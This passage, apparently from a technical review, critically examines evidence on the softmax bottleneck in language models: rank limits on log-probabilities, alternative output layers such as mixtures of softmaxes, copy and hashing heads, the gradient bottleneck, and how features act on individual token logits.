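Godey and colleagues also tried to measure how many dimensions text needs without using a neural network. They counted how often each token follows each sequence of four tokens in film reviews, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, and put the resulting probabilities in a matrix with one row per sequence. The best approximation of rank 1,000 to 2,000 halved the error, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions. Taken at face value, this would mean that even DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, with hidden sizes of 7,168, are too narrow.

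But these are probabilities, and the bottleneck limits the rank of log-probabilities. Suppose that 10,000 contexts each have a different token as their only possible continuation. Their probabilities form an identity matrix, and the relative error of its best rank-d approximation is

√(1 − d/10,000)

which falls to one half only at d = 7,500. Yet a softmax with two hidden coordinates can match all 10,000 distributions as closely as we like. Every sequence that occurs only once in the corpus contributes a row with a single 1, just like the rows in this example. The slow decline in the error is therefore little evidence that language models need 10,000 dimensions.

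Their experiment on the trained output layer of Pythia-1B shows that matrix error can be a poor predictor of loss. The model's performance began to suffer only at ranks where the best approximation to W had a relative error above 0.6, which means losing more than 36% of the sum of W's squared entries.

### Small models that get worse with more training

Godey and colleagues tried to explain why small Pythia models get worse late in training, a decline they call saturation. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss on the training text began to rise. By the end of training, the smaller models did about 8% worse than predicted by a scaling law fitted to larger ones. The 160-million-parameter model's perplexity on Lambada, a benchmark that tests the prediction of a passage's last word, rose from 24.6 at its best checkpoint to 32.9 at the end. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science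 questions, fell from 79.6% to 73.4%.

Around the same time, the singular values of the small models' output layers stopped becoming more equal, and a single large one abruptly came to dominate. In models with up to 160 million parameters, the final hidden states also began to point in similar directions. Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between a small hidden size and the high rank of the text's distributions.

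A limit on what W can express could explain why a small model stops improving, but not why it gets worse. The best checkpoint has the same hidden size as the final one, so the network had already reached the lower loss at that size, and later training must have moved it away. A small hidden size may well make that more likely, but it would still be a failure of optimization. The evidence also comes from a single family of models, because no other family with models this small had released enough intermediate checkpoints. Among other small models, the smallest GPT-2 had strongly aligned hidden states, but OPT-125m did not.

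In 2026, Godey shifted his emphasis to training. He and Artzi point out that the rank limit leaves a model's top choices unaffected in theory, so it can't be the whole explanation, and they examine how W compresses the training signal. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which adds a second source of predictions to the output layer, still says the bottleneck partly limits expressivity in practice. It cites four papers for this, but they include one in which Grivas and colleagues found no unargmaxable tokens in the language models they tested, and one in which Basri and Jacobs doubt that the bottleneck limits large models much.

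### Low rank across whole continuations

The matrices discussed so far have one column per token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, extended them to longer stretches of text. Their matrix has a row for each history (the text so far) and a column for each pair of a possible future f and a token z. Each entry is the centred logit of z after the model reads the history followed by f. If the futures include every text up to some length, a row contains everything needed to generate a continuation of that length.

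The usual bound of d doesn't apply to this matrix. Suppose d = 1, so that the centred logits after any text are a single number times a fixed vector. In principle, the network could output any value of this number for each pair of history and future, so the table of these numbers could have full rank. In general, n futures allow a rank of up to n · d, which is no restriction when n is in the thousands.

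Golowich and colleagues built matrices from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures for five trained models, including Mamba-1.4b, which isn't a transformer. To save memory, they kept only the 50 tokens that the model considered most likely after each future on its own. The singular values fell roughly as a power law,

σ_i ≈ C · i^(−α)

with α slightly above 1/2 for most matrices and about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The value 1/2 is important because the sum of the squared singular values converges only if α is larger. A fixed rank can then capture a fixed share of the matrix however large it gets. If α is below 1/2, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. An untrained OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374.

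However, "approximately low rank" is a weaker description than it sounds. With α = 0.536, the relative error of the best rank-r approximation eventually shrinks in proportion to r^(−0.036), so halving it would require about 200 million times the rank. The fitted α is also close to the threshold, and it tended to fall slightly as the researchers enlarged the matrices.

Average KL divergence is a better guide to the effect on predictions, and for OLMo-7b it fell as a consistent power law between ranks 5 and 500. This average covers only the 50 chosen tokens, but results were similar with 200 tokens and with 50 random ones. A 2025 follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, defines the approximation error as an average over histories and futures drawn from the model's own text, so common texts get more weight. It tests this approximation on OLMo2-1b.

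The low-rank structure can be used to generate text. Golowich and colleagues expressed a fragment of a Wikipedia article as a weighted sum of other histories, then generated 15 tokens by applying the same weights to those histories' logits at each step. The model never read the fragment during generation, but the continuations were mostly coherent and used information from it. When the researchers chose the weights using only the logits for the next token, the first token was good but the text soon deteriorated. The method worked to some extent even when the other histories were made of shuffled tokens.

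These results don't show that language has low rank. For the next token alone, the logits of any standard model have rank at most d by construction, so measuring them cannot show whether the text needs a higher rank. For longer continuations, the low rank is an empirical finding about trained models. It appears early in training, and different trained models share much of their structure, which suggests that they get it from the text. But the models could also share a tendency to learn the regular part of the text and smooth over the rest. To tell these explanations apart, we would need the true probabilities of long continuations, which are even harder to estimate from counts than those of single tokens.

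### Using the bottleneck to choose tokens

If the bottleneck causes a model's errors, W should contain information about where they are. The sampling method of Finlayson and colleagues uses this information through the moment-matching condition W^T p = W^T p*, where p is the model's distribution and p* the true one. A token must be possible if every distribution that satisfies the condition gives it a nonzero probability.

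The method combines this with a justification for ordinary thresholds. Suppose the model never underestimates a true log-probability by more than δ. It then assigns every token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability, which leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for any token that is truly impossible. A sampler that discards every token with a probability up to that threshold will therefore discard all the impossible tokens, but it will also discard many good ones.

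To decide about token i, the combined method looks for a distribution u with

u_i = 0, W^T u = W^T p, and u_j ≤ e^δ · p_j for every token j

This is a linear programme, and the sampler rejects the token if a solution exists. Finlayson and colleagues give an example with one hidden coordinate and three tokens, whose rows are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. At h = 2.55, the tokens' probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and the average row weighted by these probabilities is about 0.586. They set e^δ to 1.9.

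- The distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) has the right average row and stays within the limits, so the 0.33 token may be impossible.
- Without the 0.50 token, the average row can be at most 0.55, so that token must be possible.
- Without the 0.17 token, the 0.33 token would need a probability of about 0.78, but its limit is 0.63. The 0.17 token must therefore be possible too.

The sampler rejects the token with probability 0.33 and keeps the one with 0.17, which no threshold could do.

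With a full-size W, the fastest commercial solver they tried took over a minute to solve one such programme. They therefore replaced the columns of W with its 20 most important singular vectors, which reduced the time to about a second. This drops constraints, which can make the sampler reject more tokens but never accept extra ones. Tokens above the ordinary threshold don't need the programme, so the average time was about 0.1 seconds per token.

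They tested the method on GPT-2, with 5,000 OpenWebText passages as prompts. They compared it with eta sampling, whose threshold depends on the entropy of the distribution, and set both methods to reject the same share of human-written tokens. The table shows MAUVE scores for settings that keep only a few tokens. MAUVE is an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text.

| GPT-2 model | Eta sampling | With the constraint from W |
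|---|---|---|
| Small | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Medium | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Large | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| XL | 87.1 | 89.6 |

At the settings that worked best for ordinary sampling, no method was consistently best across model sizes. Human judges preferred the new method by 43% to 38% at a mild setting and by 48% to 47% at a strict one, and the rest were ties. The judges were thus almost evenly split at the strict setting, even though the new method scored better on MAUVE at strict settings.

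Using more than 20 singular vectors raised GPT-2 XL's MAUVE score further, which Finlayson and colleagues regard as direct evidence that the bottleneck causes errors. The result does show that W helps to identify bad tokens, but the errors may have another cause. After "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives " Swift" a probability of 43%, and the method rejects " Sw", at 0.22%, while keeping " will", at 0.19%. The researchers think " Sw" gets its probability because its row in W resembles the row for " Swift". A different hidden state might still have separated the two tokens, and the network may not have learned to produce it. The method would improve the text whether the error came from the bottleneck or from what the network had learned.

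The method also assumes that the model has the best fit in each context. Izzo's results make that doubtful, at least for Pythia, because they suggest that most of the models' errors on his sample come from something other than rank. In contexts with such errors, W^T p may not be close to W^T p*, and the method's guarantee no longer holds.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck has seemed harmless because nearly everyone cuts off improbable tokens when generating text. They found that the log-probabilities of GPT-2 XL have a rank of 1,600, its hidden size, and that truncation raises the rank far beyond this. The higher rank doesn't show that truncation corrects the bottleneck's errors, because deleting tokens at random would also raise it. Truncation could keep these errors out of generated text, but they would still affect perplexity, which researchers compute from the full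 distribution. Yet Llama-7B's perplexity hardly changed when the rank of its output layer was reduced by about three quarters.

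## What happens when the output layer is changed

Another way to test whether the bottleneck matters is to replace the output layer and see whether the model improves. If the rank limit harms performance, a layer without it should lower the loss, but not when the vocabulary is smaller than the hidden size, because there is then no bottleneck to remove. Some designs show both results. But a new output layer usually also changes the parameter count, the computation between h and the probabilities, and the training signal that earlier layers receive, and any of these could explain a gain.

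### Averaging several softmaxes

A mixture of softmaxes computes K hidden states from each context instead of one, along with K weights that add up to 1. Every hidden state passes through the same W and its own softmax, and the model averages the resulting distributions:

p = π_1 · softmax(W h^(1)) + … + π_K · softmax(W h^(K))

The rank argument depends on log-probabilities being logits minus a constant. In a mixture of softmaxes, each log-probability is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so the list of log-probabilities is generally not a weighted sum of the columns of W and the list of ones. The matrix of log-probabilities can therefore have rank greater than d + 1.

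In the toy model, a single softmax always makes D's probability the geometric mean of the other three, so it cannot produce (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), but an equally weighted mixture of three softmaxes can. Suitable hidden states are (2.12, −1.06), (−1.06, 2.12) and (−1.06, −1.06). The first gives A a probability of 0.83, B and C about 0.035 each, and D 0.1. The second and third give the 0.83 to B and C respectively, and D stays at 0.1. Averaging the three distributions gives A, B and C 0.3 each and D 0.1.

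A mixture still cannot produce the target (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), because it cannot rank D first either. A head can therefore exceed the rank bound and still be unable to express many distributions.

Yang and colleagues added a mixture of 15 softmaxes to AWD-LSTM, then one of the best recurrent language models. Their test perplexities of 47.69 on Penn Treebank and 40.68 on WikiText-2 were records in 2017. Both figures rely on dynamic evaluation, which keeps training the model on test text it has already predicted.

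| Test set | Ordinary softmax | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 57.3 | 54.44 |
| Penn Treebank, dynamic evaluation | 51.1 | 47.69 |
| WikiText-2 | 65.8 | 61.45 |
| WikiText-2, dynamic evaluation | 44.3 | 40.68 |
| 1B Word | 42.77 | 37.10 |

The 1B Word models were plainer recurrent networks, and the mixture there had seven softmaxes. The mixtures had about as many parameters as the models they replaced because they used a smaller d, for example 280 instead of 400 on Penn Treebank. But in most settings they took two to three times as long to train.

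### Whether rank explains the mixture's gain

To test the role of rank, Yang and colleagues built a control called a mixture of contexts. It computes the same K hidden states and weights, but takes the weighted average of the hidden states before multiplying by W. The average is a single hidden state, so the rank limit still applies.

Without a final fine-tuning step, the ordinary softmax had a perplexity of 58.95 on Penn Treebank, the control 57.55 and the mixture of softmaxes 55.97. So nearly half the improvement came from the control's extra components, which don't raise the rank. On WikiText-2 the control was slightly worse than the ordinary softmax, at 65.98 against 65.40, while the mixture reached 63.33. Averaging after the softmax helped on both datasets.

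The researchers also varied the number of softmaxes on Penn Treebank and measured the rank of the log-probabilities, which can't exceed 10,000.

| Softmaxes | Measured rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

They regard the correlation as strong support for their theory, but it looks less convincing when the other models are considered. The three-softmax model has 16 times the rank of the ordinary softmax, yet its perplexity is only 0.33 lower. The control has a rank of only 280 and beats the three-softmax model by more than a point, although it also has more components and therefore more parameters. Rank alone predicts perplexity poorly here, as we would expect if most of the extra dimensions carry tiny corrections.

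Better evidence comes from a test of character prediction. The text contained only letters and spaces, so every hidden size in the experiment was far larger than the vocabulary and the rank limit did not apply. Mixtures of 7 or 10 softmaxes scored 1.49 or 1.50 bits per character, no better than the 1.49 of an ordinary softmax of the same total size. This fits the theory, but predicting characters differs from predicting words in other ways too. A mixture may help by letting the model select a topic before it picks a word, which would be less useful for choosing among 27 characters.

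Yang and colleagues also list contexts where the mixture did much better than the control. For example, after "the south" in an article on South African politics, the mixture's top choices included "africa", "african" and "korea", while the control gave more probability to ending the sentence. The rank of W probably didn't prevent the control from ranking those three words first. By the rough formula for random matrices in the section on top-m sets, with 280 dimensions and 10,000 tokens, a typical set of 14 tokens can rank above all the others.

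### Bending the logits

A cheaper way past the rank bound is to apply a curved function to each logit. Kanai and colleagues' sigsoftmax multiplies each exponential by a sigmoid:

p_t ∝ exp(logit_t) / (1 + exp(−logit_t))

For a large positive logit, the denominator is close to 1 and the formula behaves like a softmax. For a very negative logit, it behaves like a softmax with that logit doubled. The log-probabilities therefore no longer depend linearly on h, and their rank can exceed d + 1. This function has no parameters to train. Ganea and colleagues instead let the model learn an increasing function.

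Both methods apply one increasing function to all the logits, so they leave the order of the tokens unchanged. D still can't come first in the toy model, and the two tokens on a parallelogram's diagonal still can't take the first two places. These heads change how large the gaps between probabilities can be for a given ordering. They don't let the model rank new tokens first, so that can't explain any improvement in perplexity.

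### Copying tokens from the context

*Copy-Paste Language Models* keeps the ordinary output layer and adds a second one, which predicts the next token by pointing at an earlier position in the text. About 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a standard training corpus, have already occurred in the preceding 4,000 tokens, so there is a lot to copy. A prediction has four steps:

1. The model multiplies the current hidden state by one learned matrix to get a query, and each earlier hidden state by another to get a key.
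2. A softmax over the dot products of query and keys gives every earlier position a weight. The copy probability of a token is the total weight of the positions where it occurs.
3. An extra row in W gives the probability c of copying at all. A "sink" competes with the earlier positions for weight, and its share s returns control to the ordinary layer.
4. The model mixes the two distributions, with weight c(1 − s) on copying.

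This removes the premise that every context uses the same W. The keys act as a second output matrix, which the model builds from each text. Its size depends on the length of the text rather than the vocabulary size.

The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the copying layer. At the largest size, the copying layer let a model with full attention reach the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast. For a model whose attention covers only the last 256 tokens, the factor was 2. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points, mostly from gains on LAMBADA, where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage. The copying layer added 0.5% to the parameters and about 3% to the training time.

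One experiment tested how much of this comes from the output itself. It used a 135-million-parameter model with the same output formula as before, but trained it so that the copying layer could not send any training signal to the earlier layers.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Average copy probability c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.794 | 16.34 | – |
| With copying | 2.763 | 15.85 | 0.210 |
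| With copying, signal blocked | 2.786 | 16.22 | 0.046 |

The blocked version kept only a quarter of the gain, so the more flexible output helps little unless the rest of the network can adapt to it. The paper concludes that the layer helps mainly by letting more of the training signal back into the network. But blocking the signal also stops the network from learning hidden states that make good queries and keys. The same blocking would remove much of the benefit of almost any new component, even if the old layer had let enough of the signal through.

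Models with copying also predict better when c is close to zero, which suggests that the earlier layers have improved. This could be because the signal has a wider path or because those layers have less to do. At a sequence length of 128 tokens, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models contain 13 to 15 induction heads, attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. The models with a copying layer contain only four, which may leave more capacity for other things.

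Copying did not improve byte-level models, whose hidden size is larger than their vocabulary of 257. Like the character test, this result is consistent with the bottleneck explanation but doesn't prove it, because an ordinary output layer can easily pick out one of 257 bytes, and an earlier byte is much less useful than an earlier rare word for predicting what comes next.

### Spelling tokens with hashes

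*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces both the input and the output matrix to stop the parameter count from growing with the vocabulary. The new output layer also loosens the rank bound as a side effect. Several independent hash functions each assign every token to a bucket more or less at random, and the bucket numbers together form the token's signature. For example, "cat" might have the signature (12, 40, 56) and "map" (99, 40, 3). These two tokens share bucket 40, but each token's full signature is unique.

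To predict a token, the model first uses h to compute a distribution over the first hash function's buckets. It then uses that distribution to update h, computes a distribution over the second function's buckets, and so on. A token's score is the product of its buckets' probabilities, rescaled so that the scores of the real tokens add up to 1.

A token's log-probability is the sum of its bucket logits minus a constant. With H hash functions, these logits depend linearly on H vectors of d numbers each, so the log-probabilities have rank at most H · d + 1. Three hash functions therefore roughly triple the usual limit. But the H vectors all come from the same h, so the outputs still form a d-dimensional family, which is now curved instead of flat.

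The next table shows the average of the ten benchmark scores that Xue and colleagues report at two model sizes. The version with three hashes has the same number of parameters as the standard model. The version with four hashes has more parameters, and its control is the standard model with extra layers.

| Model | 100M scale | 1B scale |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.6 | 49.2 |
| Standard with extra layers | 42.5 | 49.6 |
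| Three hashes | 40.5 | 50.8 |
| Four hashes | 41.3 | 51.6 |

At the smaller size, the deeper standard model has the highest average, although the researchers describe their own models as consistently better. At the larger size, both hash versions are ahead. On LAMBADA, for example, the three-hash model scores 35.8% and the standard one 30.4%. This improvement can't be credited to rank alone, because the design also adds nonlinear steps after the last transformer layer, changes how tokens enter the network and makes rare tokens share parameters with common ones.

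### The gradient that reaches the hidden state

A head can also affect what the rest of the network learns. Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter. Godey and Artzi argue that a small d does the most harm through its effect on the gradient, and they call this effect the gradient bottleneck.

Suppose token y comes next. The loss is −log p_y, or

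log(exp(logit_1) + … + exp(logit_V)) − logit_y

Its derivative with respect to logit t is g_t = p_t − y_t, where y_t is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. These V numbers form the logit gradient g. If we change h by a small amount δ, the logits change by Wδ, and the loss changes by

g·(Wδ) = (W^T g)·δ

The gradient with respect to the hidden state h is W^T g, where W is the unembedding matrix and g is the gradient with respect to the logits. It equals the average of the rows of W, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the row of the correct token. The layers before W receive only the d entries of this gradient for each prediction, so any part of g that is perpendicular to every column of W has no effect on their updates.

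If D comes next in the toy model with h = (2, 1), then g is (0.662, 0.244, 0.004, −0.910) and W^T g is (0.658, 0.239). The entry of g with the largest magnitude, the one for D, has no effect on W^T g because D's row of W is zero. Only 17% of the squared length of g lies in the plane that the columns of W span. W^T g is still the exact gradient of the loss with respect to h, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces the loss at least as fast as any other step of the same length.

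The argument extends to whole batches. If HW^T is the matrix of logits for all contexts, a small training step changes it by a matrix of rank at most 2d, because the changes in H and W each contribute at most d. Godey and Artzi prove that the matrix of logit gradients for all contexts usually has rank close to V, so a step can't match it exactly. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the mismatch is at least as large as the singular values beyond the first 2d.

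They add that mixtures and other nonlinear heads don't avoid this, because the derivative of any function of d numbers has rank at most d. In Yang and colleagues' mixture of softmaxes for Penn Treebank, the last recurrent layer outputs 620 numbers, from which the model computes 15 hidden states of 280 numbers each. The gradient that returns to the recurrent layer can vary in up to 620 directions. In their mixture of contexts, the gradient has to pass through a single vector of 280 numbers. The comparison between the two models was meant to isolate the effect of the output's rank, but their gradients also differ.

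### Training with a narrow head

To measure the effect on real training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on some 11 billion tokens. All used the same six-layer transformer with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152. They differed only in the maximum rank of W, which ranged from 32 to 4,096 and was set by making W the product of two thinner matrices. The model with the highest maximum rank reached the final loss of the one with the lowest after only 700 million tokens, about 16 times as fast.

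| Rank of W | Average benchmark score | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 | 406.6 |
| 128 | 46.3 | 73.2 |
| 512 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 | 37.3 |

The 16-fold difference is an extreme case because no current model of this kind has a head of rank 32. Over 95% of the improvement in the benchmark average came by rank 1,024, which is about where output layers trained on frozen networks also stopped improving much. The validation loss still differed among all eight models, so a wider head kept helping a little.

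A low-rank W restricts the outputs and the gradient together, and this experiment cannot tell us which restriction did the damage.

### What the missing 95% means

Godey and Artzi also found that in finished models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, 95 to 99% of the logit gradient, measured by its norm (length), fails to reach h. They describe this as destroying nearly all of the supervision signal.

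The missing and surviving parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full gradient. If the missing part has 95% of the full gradient's length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, not 5%. At 99%, the surviving part has 14%, not 1%. This matches the cosines between the full and surviving gradients, most of which were between 0.1 and 0.3.

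A random subspace would lose about as much. On average, a random d-dimensional subspace keeps a share d/V of a vector's squared length. With Llama 3 8B's hidden size of 4,096 and vocabulary of 128,256, that is 3.2%, so the missing part has √(1 − 0.032) = 98.4% of the vector's length. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, by the same two researchers, confirms that a trained output layer loses about as much as a random matrix of the same shape. The percentage mostly reflects the ratio of d to V, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular model has been harmed.

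Even when h is the best possible, the whole logit gradient can be lost before it reaches h. In the toy model, the best hidden state for the target (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) is (0, 0). The logit gradient g, averaged over the tokens that come next, is (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, −0.45). Multiplying it by W gives (0, 0), so none of it reaches h. The error left in g can't be corrected by any hidden state while W stays the same. For a single context with a fixed W, the gradient bottleneck is therefore the same limit as the one on expressible distributions, as it appears in the backward pass.

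W can change, though, and its own gradient isn't compressed. Row t moves in proportion to −g_t · h, so every one of the V errors counts. If a step with learning rate η changes only W, the logits in context c change by

−η · [(h_c·h_1) g_1 + (h_c·h_2) g_2 + …]

where the sum runs over the contexts in the batch. The term for c itself is its complete logit gradient, multiplied by the squared length of h_c. The other terms are errors from contexts with similar hidden states, which may help or interfere. In the earlier toy example, with h = (2, 1) and D as the next token, repeated steps of this kind would carry D's row out of the triangle, and D could then rank first.

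A trained unembedding matrix W could keep more of the gradient than it does. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions contain about 70% of the gradient of a batch. W has twice as many columns, but they don't line up with those directions. Godey and Artzi also find that the gradient W does keep can promote the wrong words. When "May" is the correct next word in a sentence about John Wayne's date of birth, it also promotes other months and the words "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem".

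Moving h towards the row for "May" raises the logit of every token with a similar row. This seems useful for the other months, which are plausible in the same sentence, and it lets a model learn about many tokens from one example. But it is clearly unhelpful for "Mayhem", which rarely fits where a month does.

They also compare two ways of changing a batch's logits by a given amount. Moving the logits directly along g reduces the loss by orders of magnitude more than moving h along its gradient. But direct movement gives every context its own V free numbers, which amounts to memorising the batch. No network that shares its parameters across contexts could follow g exactly, even with d equal to V.

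### A language that repeats one symbol

To study training separately from expressiveness, Godey and Artzi invented SpamLang, a language in which every text consists of one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times. In theory, a model with d = 2 could express it. They trained transformers with d = 576 on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The models learned the small vocabularies easily. As the vocabulary grew, they became more sensitive to high learning rates, and at the largest sizes none of the rates they tried worked properly. A model with 131,072 symbols repeated the given symbol at most a few times before producing others.

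W can express the answer, so its rank doesn't explain the failure. But changing the vocabulary size affects more than the gradient. In a direct reply, *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) points to the amount of data per symbol. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences of each symbol at the largest vocabulary, but each text repeats a single symbol, so these come from only about five separate texts.

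Murugan tested this with a simple model that had to map each of 1,024 symbols to another. The model got everything right with 128 separate examples per symbol, but reached 26.6% accuracy on the same number of tokens when it had two examples, each repeated 64 times. Repeating examples made no difference when the number of separate examples stayed at four.

This is a good explanation for a model that has to learn each symbol separately, but it doesn't fully cover SpamLang, where the answer is always the symbol just read. With tied weights, the network could simply pass the symbol's row through to the output, because a random row nearly always has its highest dot product with itself when d is far above 2 log V, which is about 24 for 131,072 symbols. The network would then need to learn one rule instead of 131,072. Murugan's shuffled mapping removes this shortcut, while Godey and Artzi tried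 tied weights and saw no strong effect. It is unexplained why their tied models didn't learn such an easy solution. This failure is probably the best evidence for some kind of training problem, but a compressed gradient is only one possible cause.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* repeats the experiment with up to 512,000 symbols. The ordinary model's accuracy falls to 34% at that size, while the copying layer solves the task at every size. This success is weak evidence about gradients, because every earlier position in SpamLang holds the correct answer. The copying layer therefore gives that answer a probability of 1 even before training, wherever the layer points, and the model only has to learn to turn copying on.

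### Restricting the gradient alone

Murugan also ran an experiment on the question that the 2-billion-parameter models left open. His models computed ordinary logits from a full-rank W and updated W as usual, but the gradient sent back to h was computed from a low-rank approximation of W and then rescaled to its normal size. He compared them with models whose W really had low rank, using byte-level models with d = 32 and models with d = 96 and a vocabulary of 8,192. The table shows how much each restriction raised the validation loss, averaged over five runs.

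| Model | Rank | Gradient only | Outputs and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, d = 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes, d = 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes, d = 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 8,192 tokens, d = 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Restricting only the gradient accounts for between a third and two thirds of the damage. If the proportions were similar in large models, a sizeable part of Godey and Artzi's 16-fold difference would not come from the gradient. It is far from certain that they are similar, because Murugan's largest model has only 2.26 million parameters and trained on 1.23 million tokens.

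The experiment also removes directions in which h could have moved to lower the loss, whereas an ordinary output layer removes only directions in which h can't move the logits at all. So the result confirms that a usable gradient is valuable but leaves open whether the rest of the logit gradient would help.

In a separate test, Murugan kept the gradient for h intact but removed from W's update the part of g that doesn't reach h. The byte model's loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, a larger increase than in any of the experiments above, so the supposedly lost signal evidently matters a lot for training W.

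He also gave a byte model with 256 real output classes up to 3,840 extra classes that were never correct. The loss hardly changed. This is a weak test of the bottleneck, because a model soon learns to give such classes almost no probability. Their entries in g then shrink towards zero, and the gradient is no harder to compress than it was without them.

If the compression wastes useful signal, a second path for that signal should speed up training, but none of the paths Murugan tried reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. They included random matrices, extra losses at intermediate layers and a path that followed the largest recent directions of g. Godey and Artzi tried pushing W towards orthogonal columns, penalising updates that strayed from the logit gradient, and replacing the returning signal with one from a random matrix. All three made training slower.

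A more direct test would be to train the same network twice, once with a rank-512 head throughout and once with a full-rank head that is cut to rank 512 near the end. Both finished models would have the same limit on their outputs, so if the second had a clearly lower loss, the difference would have to come from training.

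## How cleanly an internal feature can act on single tokens

The matrix W, which narrows the training signal during backpropagation, also spreads every change in the hidden state over the logits of the whole vocabulary. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are directions or units in a network that respond to something recognisable, such as French text. Some features also seem to have a recognisable effect on the output, such as making one word more likely. But a feature can change the V logits only through the d numbers in the hidden state, so its effects on different tokens can't be independent.

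Suppose a feature adds a vector f to the hidden state. Token t's logit then changes by w_t·f, whatever the hidden state was before. Subtracting the mean change, as usual, leaves the feature's logit effect, which for token t is

e_t = (w_t − w̄)·f

where w̄ is the average row of W. Doubling f doubles every entry. This formula applies to vectors added after the final normalisation. A feature in an earlier layer first passes through later layers and the normalisation, so its f can differ from one context to another.

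People can mean three different things when they say that a feature maps cleanly onto a token:

- The feature isolates the token: the token's logit changes, and all other logits stay the same relative to one another.
- The feature favours the token: its logit rises more than any other.
- The feature makes the token dominant: the token ends up with nearly all the probability.

In the toy model, f = (1, 0) changes the logits of A, B, C and D by 1, 0, −1 and 0. It favours A but doesn't affect A alone, because C's logit also falls relative to B's and D's. If the four tokens start with equal probabilities, f at ten times the strength gives A a probability of 0.9999.

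Favouring a token is usually possible, but isolating one is much harder. By the convex-hull theorem, some direction favours token t exactly when w_t lies outside the convex hull of the other rows, which seems to be true of nearly every token in trained language models. A strong enough push in that direction also makes the token dominant, although the final normalisation limits the push's strength.

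### Moving one token and no other

A direction f isolates token t only if it has the same dot product with every unembedding row except w_t. This requires all the other rows to lie on one hyperplane and w_t to lie off it.

With d = 2 the boundary is a line, and no three rows of the toy matrix lie on a line that misses the fourth, so no direction isolates any of its tokens. In the alternative toy matrix from the section on rank, A, B and C lie on a line, and f = (1, 0) raises D's logit by 1 without changing theirs. But their positions on that line also mean that B's logit is always halfway between A's and C's.

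The number of dimensions required rises with each isolated token. Suppose that direction f_j isolates token t_j for each j = 1, …, k, and that at least one token is outside this group. Let c_j be the common dot product of f_j with every row other than t_j's.

1. The k directions are linearly independent. To see this, suppose that a_1 f_1 + … + a_k f_k is zero. Its dot product with the row of a token outside the group is a_1 c_1 + … + a_k c_k, so this number is zero. For t_1, the dot product is the same number plus a_1 times the difference between w_{t_1}·f_1 and c_1. That must be zero too, and the difference isn't, so a_1 is zero. The same argument works for every other coefficient.

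2. A space of d dimensions has at most d linearly independent directions, so k is at most d.

3. The row of every token outside the group satisfies the k equations w_i·f_j = c_j. Each equation removes one dimension, so all these rows lie in a flat space of d − k dimensions.

When k = d, no dimensions remain to distinguish the other rows, so they are all identical. GPT-2 small could isolate 768 tokens, but the other 49,489 would then have equal logits in every context, apart from any fixed biases, so context could not change their probabilities relative to one another.

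Isolating a few tokens uses few dimensions. If GPT-2 small isolated 100 tokens, the other tokens would still have 668 of its 768 dimensions. But a trained unembedding matrix is unlikely to isolate even one token, because more than 50,000 rows would have to lie exactly on the same hyperplane, and nothing in the training loss requires that.

### How much of the effect one token can receive

One measure of how close a feature comes to isolating its target token t is that token's share of the squared logit effect, e_t² divided by the sum of the squares over all tokens. The largest share any direction can give t is the token's leverage score, which statisticians use to find unusual data points.

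Let A be W with its average row subtracted, and assume A still has rank d. We can change the coordinates of the hidden state so that the columns of A have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, without changing the set of possible logit effects. Let q_t be token t's row in the new coordinates and y the feature's vector. The feature's effect on t is q_t·y, and the squared effects on all tokens sum to the squared length of y. Token t's share of this sum is therefore largest when y points along q_t, and it then equals the squared length of q_t.

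Adding up the scores of all tokens means adding up the squares of all the matrix's entries. It has d columns of length 1, so the total is d. The thesis-length *Computation and Applications of Euclidean and Normed Representations of Massive Data* (2026) lists both facts for a general matrix, along with a formula that needs no change of coordinates:

leverage of t = a_t^T (A^T A)^(−1) a_t

where a_t is row t of A. The scores add up to the rank of A, which is d − 1 if some direction raises all logits equally.

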